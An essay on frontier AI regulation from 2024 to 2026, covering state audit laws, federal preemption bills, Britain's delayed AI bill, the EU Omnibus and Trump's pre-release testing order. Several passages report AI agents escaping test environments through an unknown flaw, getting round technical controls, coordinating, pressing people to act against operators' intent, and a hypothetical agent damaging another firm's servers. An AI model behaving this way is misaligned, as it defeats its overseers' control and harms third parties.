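Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to go clearly beyond disclosure. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act also has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing their reports. Wiener had removed a similar audit requirement from SB 53 the summer before.

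The Illinois audits address half of the problem that critics found in California's law. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards. Larkfield, the imaginary developer that promised cyber tests and never ran them, would therefore probably fail an audit, but a developer that had promised very little would pass.

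Davis Wright Tremaine also considers the whistleblower rules an advance on California's, but SB 53 already has the anonymous channel and monthly updates the firm cites. Employees' access to a hotline run by the state's attorney general does appear to be new.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws on auditors. AB 1405 covers registration, and SB 813 creates a voluntary credential.

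| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Largest fine for developers | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | developers of models above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections | $1 million per violation | signed September 2025, in force January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | the same two tiers | as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, ownership filings and no whistleblower protections | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | signed December 2025, in force January 2027 |
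| Illinois SB 315 | the same two tiers | as in New York, plus whistleblower protections and a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | signed July 2026, in force January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | auditors who check compliance with state laws | registration with the state | no duty on developers | signed September 2026, registration from 2029 |
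| California SB 813 | organisations that verify AI systems | none, since the credential is voluntary | no duty on developers | signed September 2026 |

California now supervises auditors, but developers don't have to hire them. Illinois requires audits without licensing the people who carry them out. The two systems could work together, since the same few companies fall under both states' laws, and a developer might well choose an auditor with Californian credentials to meet the Illinois requirement, though it doesn't have to. Virginia's legislators considered a licensing system for auditors in 2026 but settled for a study.

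Dougherty (2026) reported from the signing in Chicago that state legislators estimated California, New York and Illinois account for about 40% of the American AI market. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called the three laws "essentially a national framework". That is a fair description of the publication requirements, because a safety framework posted for Californians is available to everyone, but the power to enforce the laws remains with each state.

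### Why companies wanted matching laws, or one

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but praised it eight months after Newsom signed it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, the company wrote that the laws of California, New York and Illinois (where Pritzker had yet to sign) showed "a meaningful consensus" on how to govern frontier AI. It wanted Congress to adopt their common requirements, an approach it called "reverse federalism", and then to preempt state laws on the same risks.

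Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Both companies publicly backed SB 315, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, a brief summary on an aggregator site, while trade groups warned about liability and the effect on open-source work. Meta's tone changed the most. It had wanted the ten-year moratorium, which would have blocked SB 53, but welcomed the law once Newsom signed it.

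These positions make commercial sense. A developer that already publishes a safety framework can comply cheaply with a second state's law if it has the same requirements, but its costs rise when states define incidents differently, set other deadlines or add new duties. Matching state laws reduce those costs, but only Congress can guarantee that the next legislature won't add its own requirements, and Illinois had just added an audit.

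Trade associations cared about a much wider set of laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most and might lead some services to leave a state altogether. CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expected from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. He counted all state AI laws, 131 of them enacted in 2025 alone, so the figure is little use for judging three laws that cover a handful of developers.

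OpenAI accepted more duties than any state had imposed. Its blueprint called for yearly independent audits and, once CAISI had enough staff, a mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluators missed their deadline.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the OpenAI document from which it takes its title, argued that the main danger was the order of events. Congress could override state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests and certify assessors. In the meantime, the state laws would be gone and the federal system would not yet work. The objection is strong, although Congress could meet it by delaying preemption until the federal system was running. Khan also noted that Anthropic published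 its own proposal eight days after OpenAI's. Anthropic's proposal would have the government test models much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, with power to block or reverse a release.

### The Great American AI Act

Trump's advisers had sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 that again asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion". On 4 June, two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more detailed proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act.

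Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support overriding state laws, according to LawAI. Trahan wrote that she was moved by the announcement that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had groundbreaking abilities in cyberattack and defence. She promised to meet the challenges of AI "without smothering American innovation" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

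Most of the draft's rules for frontier developers follow the state laws closely, including the 10^26 threshold, published frameworks and incident reports. It would add:

- a check every six months by a licensed "independent verification organisation", which would assess whether a developer's precautions were adequate as well as whether it had complied
- fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation, so that a report 30 days late could cost $30 million
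- a duty to report incidents in which nobody was harmed

In return, states could not make or enforce laws specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people sell and use AI, and their general laws would still apply. This was far narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but the Future of Privacy Forum thought courts would struggle to separate development from use. For example, a chatbot law that forces a company to retrain its model arguably regulates both.

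On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year bar, warning that technology companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." By 8 June the White House was working with Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the moratorium, on a competing package that paired preemption with protections for children and creators. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) concluded that the Obernolte–Trahan draft was unlikely to be the vehicle for AI policy in that Congress.

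### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors broke up their 269-page draft, which would have needed attention from as many as eight House committees, and introduced its safety rules separately on 23 July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act. Most of the sponsors mentioned innovation. Obernolte wanted regulation to keep pace "without undermining American innovation", and the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin said "Innovation and guardrails are not opposites", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). To show why guardrails mattered, Houchin said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

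The bill has three tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. Developers that have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also give a verification organisation continuing access to their records.

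Spending is a better guide than revenue to who is building dangerous models, since a new laboratory can spend billions before it sells anything. A spending test partly addresses the criticism that California's $500 million revenue threshold would miss small firms with powerful models, though a firm that trains cheaply would still have only the lightest duties.

The bill goes well beyond any enacted state law in two places. The verification organisation must judge whether the largest developers keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines this as mitigation "adequate to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". Neither SB 53 nor SB 315 requires this outside judgement on substance. But the test could be easy for a popular model to pass, because its expected benefits might outweigh a small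 chance of a terrible accident, and it depends on someone's estimates of both the benefits and the risk.

The other addition would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company for 90 days if he found in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. He could renew the order only on a new finding. He could also issue a provisional 45-day order while he investigated. The developer could demand a quick hearing and go to court. Anyone who broke an order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so it would limit the government as well as the companies.

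The change is smaller for Larkfield, whose agent escaped and damaged another firm's servers without hurting anyone. Larkfield probably had no duty to report the incident in California, but it would under the FRONTIER Act, because loss of control counts as a critical incident even if nobody dies.

Obernolte and Trahan also narrowed the preemption clause. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting. States would keep their laws on minors, on how businesses use AI, and on their own purchases. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws were safe.

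The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, according to Trahan's office. It did not satisfy Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wrote in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption remained controversial and that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that turned the preemption clause into a floor, so that the federal law would override only weaker state laws. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Politico reported that the new version would also add disclosure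 and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors, and that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

A federal floor would protect Illinois's audits and New York's 72-hour deadline if they counted as stronger than the federal rules, but someone would have to decide whether they did, and the answer may differ from clause to clause. A floor would also deny companies much of what they wanted from a federal law, since states could still pass stricter laws every year. On 22 November the National Governors Association took a bipartisan position between the two, asking Congress to oversee risks of national and international scope and to let states govern how people use AI.

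Fiefia, Schruers and Butler debated these issues in Washington on 1 December, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Schruers expected some movement in Congress but doubted it would be comprehensive. Butler did not expect a president to sign a bill within a year, and Fiefia planned to bring his own bill back to the Utah legislature.

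## July 2024 to September 2026: Britain's delayed AI bill, the EU's simplification and the New Delhi summit

British ministers had an easier route to a frontier AI law than members of Congress. They had no state laws to displace, and Labour won a large enough majority in the general election of 4 July 2024 to pass a bill without other parties' votes. Its manifesto had promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech two weeks later, which set out the new government's planned laws, ministers promised only to seek appropriate legislation. By the end of November 2026 they had not introduced a bill.

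### From a promise to an action plan

Labour moved faster on growth. On 26 July 2024 Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, announced that the government would draw up an AI Opportunities Action Plan. He wrote in a statement to Parliament that Britain "cannot afford to miss" what AI could do for productivity and public services (UK Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2024). He launched the plan in the House of Commons on 13 January 2025 and called AI "the technology set to define our shared future economic and social progress" (Hansard, 2025).

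The government accepted most of the plan's recommendations in full, according to written evidence to Parliament from Handley Gill, a consultancy. The government argued in its response, in terms Conservative ministers could have used, that a regime that "addresses risks and actively supports innovation" would drive trust in AI and therefore adoption. Taken at face value, this is a reason to regulate early, because people have to trust AI before they adopt it. Ministers used it to support a plan that was mainly about building and buying AI. Handley Gill also noted that human rights did not appear in either the plan or the response.

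### "Tomorrow's models, not today's"

Ministers kept promising an AI law while its date slipped. In July 2025 Baroness Twycross was still promising legislation that would keep burdens on business low. In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry that October, published by the UK Parliament, a critic said the consultation on the bill had reportedly been delayed until the new year. The critic added that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The critic expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

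The phrase was attractive because no company would have had to change a product it already sold. But future models would become existing ones once they were released, so each year of delay would either leave another generation of models outside the law or oblige ministers to change which models it covered.

In the meantime the government promoted AI assurance, meaning outside checks on AI systems. Ministers argued in UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025) that a world-leading market in such checks would increase trust and economic growth. Illinois later required large developers to hire auditors. Britain wanted to build the market without that requirement, so the market depended on companies choosing to pay for checks.

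For everything else, ministers relied on existing regulators, as the Conservatives had. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported in February 2026 that Britain had at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none devoted to it. The regulators who gave evidence wanted more money and closer cooperation, and warned that new statutory powers alone would not solve the problem. Their view deserves weight because they do the work, though they might also lose some of it to a single AI regulator.

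Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister since September 2025, defended this arrangement in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, arguing that existing laws already applied to AI. In the Commons on 20 May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, he listed three ways the government was making AI responsible: the AI Security Institute, the assurance industry, and "robust regulation at the point of use". He was responding to an MP who had raised scientists' warnings that advanced AI might pose risks on a par with nuclear weapons. Regulation at the point of use is a poor answer to those warnings, because a model can cause harm during testing, before it has any users.

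The government did act on some specific harms. In February 2026 the prime minister promised a crackdown on AI chatbots, according to Influence's *February AI policy update* (2026), a roundup for public relations professionals. Narayan later said he had banned the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. These measures concern what people do with AI, so they fit the older approach.

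Labour therefore kept most of what "pro-innovation" had stood for, including sector regulators, voluntary access to frontier models and the claim that trust leads to adoption. Ministers rarely used the label as a title for their own policy. In June 2026 a minister wrote in the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) that Britain should be the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, which would be possible only "if people have the confidence this technology is safe". Four days earlier, a Conservative peer, Lord Holmes of Richmond, had pressed Labour to consider a cross-sector AI law (Hansard, 2026).

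In February 2024 the Conservatives had published the conditions under which they would legislate. Labour had promised to legislate but offered no comparable list, so it was hard to tell what it was waiting for. A wish to stay on good terms with Washington and American investors would explain the delay, and so would uncertainty about what to put in the bill.

### The update of 7 September 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, with Labour still in government, and promoted Narayan to a post that attends cabinet. That summer, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute went beyond what their operators had intended. Narayan reported to Parliament on the incidents on 7 September in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026).

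He described agents that got round technical controls, reached real systems they were not supposed to touch, and tried to get people to do things the agents' operators had not intended. In one case, an agent used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days. Narayan pointed out that all of this happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. He thought existing best practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

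The government's response included:

- £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a government team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents
- advice from the National Cyber Security Centre on using agents safely, with formal guidance and standards to follow
- the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make operators of critical services such as health, energy and transport manage cyber threats, including those that AI makes possible
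- £210 million for the cyber security of public services and £90 million for the wider economy

This was the only bill Narayan named, and its duties would fall largely on organisations that an agent might attack. His own account suggests that the gap lies with the people running the agents. If best practice would have prevented the incidents, they had not followed it, and the natural remedy is to require them to. He also said that the affected organisations in each incident had met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions, so better defences might not have been enough. He left open whether to strengthen protections through the government's cyber guidance or a forthcoming statutory code.

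A reasonable defence of his position is that most frontier developers are American, and Britain would struggle to supervise how they run their tests in California. Narayan said that no country could deal with these risks alone. Still, Britain could make safe testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, an option the update did not discuss.

Narayan justified the measures on grounds of opportunity and security, and never used the word "innovation". The same month, the government published an AI risk toolkit for public bodies, with nine categories of risk. The law firm TLT (2026) saw it as another sign that policymakers favoured practical tools over AI-specific law.

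### The committee's case for a bill

A week after Narayan's update, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers from several parties, called for a comprehensive AI law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee had gathered evidence since July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions. Most of its examples involved AI far less advanced than frontier models, including software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people and systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause.

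The committee found that the law deals with AI mainly once somebody uses it, and that large developers can pass liability on to customers who are less able to find or fix a fault. The Conservatives had illustrated this problem in February 2024 with Ms Smith, the job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool. Two and a half years later, no regulator could test a model before release or stop its release, and the AI Security Institute still had no statutory power.

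In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by* (2026), a summary of the report, its members set out a bill that would:

- ban uses incompatible with human rights, after a public consultation on the details
- require approval in advance for other systems with a high risk of harming those rights
- make everyone in the supply chain, from designer to user, check for unacceptable risks
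- create one independent AI oversight body that could punish wrongdoing

According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the candidates for prohibition also included developing very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence.

The committee used the government's vocabulary to ask for much stricter rules. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, wanted "proportionate" regulation, and the committee said a law should avoid unjustified burdens on business so that British companies could innovate. But it also quoted a witness who said, "The only growth worth having is one that protects human rights." Ministers usually argued that safety mattered because it helped growth. The witness's argument gives a government a reason to protect people even when customers would not notice the protection.

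The proposal's breadth is both a strength and a weakness. A bill covering prison software, facial recognition and superintelligence would take years to write, while a short one on frontier developers could pass sooner but leave Ms Smith no better off. The Information Commissioner's Office also told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", Mondaq reported.

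Backbenchers had introduced a series of private members' bills on AI, the latest of which was an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

### "We will legislate wherever necessary"

Ministers spoke more urgently that autumn, but their commitments barely changed. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The same day the foreign secretary told the UN Security Council that companies "cannot simply be left to their own devices" and that there was no need to choose between progress and safety (FCDO, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

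In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, the minister said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," but immediately added that the government would not look to law alone. He cited the factory inspectorate of 1833. Earlier laws to protect children in mills, he said, achieved little until the state had inspectors to enforce them. This is a good argument for building expertise inside government but a weaker one for waiting to legislate, because the inspectors had laws to enforce and the AI Security Institute has none. A government announcement that day mentioned "examining stronger legal protections", as WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported, but did not say what they might be.

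The government replied to the human rights committee in late November, after the two-month deadline. It did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal basis for the institute, and said it would keep the existing framework under review, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Sobel had already criticised a wait-and-see approach to the fast-moving AI industry, TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reported.

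Byrne's committee then asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, estimated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that safeguards would give small firms the confidence to adopt AI. Ministers had used the argument about trust and adoption to support voluntary testing, but the committee used it to call for a new regulator. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator would have power to demand independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and prohibit a release.

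On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could build their successors without human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that he cited a letter in which the institute wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations". He proposed four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

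Burnham hoped to turn the guardrails into an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI. At home, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions no bill on frontier developers, only the cyber security bill and a request that AI companies be transparent and responsible. His position was very different from the one in Kyle's speech of January 2025, but companies could still legally ignore his request.

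### Simplification in Brussels

The European Union had already passed the kind of law that the human rights committee wanted. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses, sets strict duties for high-risk ones and has separate rules for general-purpose models. By 2025 the European Commission was talking more about competitiveness and "simplification", but changing the Act required another law.

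The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that explains how companies could comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk.

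Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer writes a framework, much as in California. But the Code also lists risks the developer must examine, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and the developer must decide in advance how much risk it will accept. Signing is optional, but a company that refuses must show some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which suggests that it found the provisions on severe risk easiest to accept.

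The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025 and in force from July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, which delayed the new protections for job applicants by 16 months. Duties for AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028. The Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

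The Omnibus did not change the timetable for frontier models. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are roughly the powers that both British committees found missing. TLT reported in October that the EU's AI Board was still preparing to put the Act into practice, so it was too early to judge how firmly the Commission would use its new powers.

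Europe had therefore delayed the rules on hiring tools and kept those on the models underneath, whose developers British law still barely reached.

### Promotion and safety in one statute

South Korea and Japan have each passed laws that both support the AI industry and address its risks. South Korea's Act, which took effect in January 2026, has both the development of AI and the establishment of trust in its title. It provides for research funding and data centres, and requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of high-impact systems and very large models. It gives the country's AI safety institute a statutory basis, which Britain has declined to give its own. The largest fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

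Japan's law, passed in May 2025, puts more emphasis on promoting AI. It set up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice, but the Act contains no fines. Combining safety and innovation in one statute makes it easier for a legislature to say that they belong together, but in both countries the safety provisions were weaker than those promoting innovation.

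### New Delhi

India hosted the fourth global summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Influence described the summit as having shifted focus and broadened its ambition. The organisers wanted to discuss who benefits from AI, particularly in poorer countries. One of the programme's seven themes covered both safety and trust, and others included skills, science and access to computing power.

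More than 80 countries endorsed the closing declaration, including the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, and China. Ten countries and the EU had signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, which used "safe" as its first adjective for AI. In the Paris declaration, "safe, secure and trustworthy" came at the end of a list of seven adjectives. The New Delhi signatories referred to secure, trustworthy and robust AI and linked it to public trust and economic benefit, an argument Gina Raimondo had made for the American safety institute in 2024.

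The United States signed the declaration, but Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. The declaration did not provide for any. Its safety measures were voluntary, mainly a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice for countries to use. The Americans may also have found it easier to sign because the title no longer included "inclusive" and "sustainable", the words reportedly behind some of their objections in Paris.

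## January to August 2026: US model testing returns as "innovation and security"

In February 2026, the month Kratsios spoke in New Delhi, the White House pressed Utah's senate to drop a mild transparency bill. Three months later, the administration was drafting an order for federal agencies to examine the most advanced American models before release.

### A model that finds software flaws

The main cause was Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April. It had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that Anthropic gave the model to selected partners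 first so that they could strengthen their defences before it became more widely available.

Suppose a model can find a flaw in a rural hospital's records software. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, a criminal and the software's maker can find the flaw at the same time. The criminal can use it immediately, but the maker has to write a patch and the hospital has to install it. If the maker gets the model a month early, the patch may be in place before the criminal starts looking.

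Early access therefore clearly benefits cyber security, and the delay is short. The argument is weaker for other dangers. Nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen in a month, and giving hospitals early access does little to stop a model that evades its operators.

Mythos also met Commerce Secretary Lutnick's 2025 standard of "demonstrable risks", because it had produced a working attack on a real browser. A briefing from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) on the eventual order cited models that could find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex cyber operations with little human help.

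Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly became one of the administration's strongest advocates for taking these models seriously. His side's evidence came from Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply-chain risk shortly before Mythos appeared. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had wanted a guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models in autonomous weapons or for domestic surveillance, and it sued to overturn the label.

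### CAISI's new agreements

CAISI already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research.

NIST gave more detail than it had in 2024 about how the testing works. Developers often provide versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none, because refusals would keep testers from seeing what the model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that had not been released.

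The public could read very few of these 40 evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an anonymous news summary, describes them all as published, but NIST called them "completed", and the individual models in CAISI's published evaluations were Chinese. The summary also reports that White House officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments.

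In 2024 the institute had described its agreements as a way to evaluate and reduce "safety risks". The 2026 announcement does not use the word "safety" and refers instead to national security, AI security and international competition. The core activity is the same. Developers voluntarily let staff examine their models before release, and the staff cannot stop a release. The office had been doing this work for almost a year under the name Lutnick gave it, and the work now covered five developers instead of two.

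### The signing that Trump called off

Officials had meanwhile been considering a stronger plan, which some of them publicly compared to an "FDA for AI", according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether companies may sell a new medicine, so the comparison implied that the government could keep a model off the market. Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft would have made the review mandatory. By mid-May the White House had backed away from this, and E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* described a voluntary review that could start up to 90 days before release.

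On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call*, an article on the legal site Lawfare (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

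Most accounts credit David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser. He phoned the president on Wednesday night or Thursday morning, depending on the report. According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which cites Politico, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become compulsory. SiliconANGLE (2026), also citing Politico, reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg objected too, while OpenAI supported the order.

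Gizmodo mentions a more mundane explanation, that the top chief executives couldn't come and would have sent deputies. These accounts all rely on unnamed sources. The best support for the Sacks version is that Trump's public explanation closely matches one of Sacks's reported arguments.

Somebody also called the draft "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Lennett attributes the remark to Sacks, while Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute it to an unnamed source explaining Trump's decision. The label fits poorly, since the draft dealt almost entirely with hacking and never mentioned loss of control. The remark suggests that the security framing had not fully separated the testing from the safety movement, at least among Trump's advisers.

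Others on the right wanted more regulation. Days earlier, Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to require testing of advanced models.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the cancelled order was about as mild as a serious response could be. They accepted that participating companies would release their models later than others, and that officials who helped choose the early users could favour some firms. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed to a recent three-month period with six model releases. With 90-day reviews, all six could have been waiting at once.

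But they argued that even if the order were cancelled, officials would still ask for access to models, through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They also said that hospitals or large firms might hesitate to adopt new models if nobody had an orderly way to check them. Biden's officials had likewise defended the safety institute by arguing that confidence in AI would encourage adoption.

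### Draft and signed order compared

Trump signed the order privately on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. Accounts seem to conflict on how much the text had changed. Lennett noted that the review window had fallen from 90 days to 30. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the signed text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft.

Both are right. Gizmodo printed the whole draft, and a comparison with the signed version, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), turns up two changes of substance:

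- The government may have a covered model for up to 30 days, where the draft said up to 90.
- The agencies that write the framework must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, where the draft named only the director.

The other differences are stylistic, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government". Trump's assurance that the review would not become a licensing system is worded identically in both versions, so he did not add it to satisfy Sacks.

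A shorter window deals with the complaint about delay, and some in the industry had wanted only 14 days, but it does not address the fear that a voluntary system would become compulsory. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, made this point in the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), writing that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

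### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump opened Executive Order 14409 by crediting American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He added that advanced AI brought "new national security considerations" that needed coordinated action. The order's policy is to "promote AI innovation and security" by strengthening computer systems, protecting American inventions from theft and developing the country's AI capabilities.

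Most of the firm instructions concern the government's own computers. Within 30 days, officials had to prioritize defending military and intelligence systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to issue binding directives for civilian ones. CISA also had to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get better defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

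The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA had the same 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with willing companies. It would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which ones were real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. Coordination matters because a model like Mythos can report far more flaws than a maintenance team can repair, and several companies may report the same one. Frazier and Rozenshtein found it odd that the Treasury would lead, and guessed that Bessent's influence explained it.

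Section 3 contains the testing provisions, which agencies had 60 days to carry out. The director of the NSA decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

Trump's wording puts the government's 30 days before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", whereas many press reports describe them as a period before public release. The trusted partners would then need time with the model before the public got it, so the whole delay could exceed a month. Trump also gave no instructions for what should happen if the testers found a model too dangerous to release.

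The order does not name CAISI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is among the bodies to be consulted on the framework, but the NSA is not required to consult it when deciding which models are covered. Frazier and Rozenshtein had described the draft as an extension of CAISI's testing. As written, the order looks more like a transfer of that work from CAISI, which had already done 40 evaluations, to an intelligence agency.

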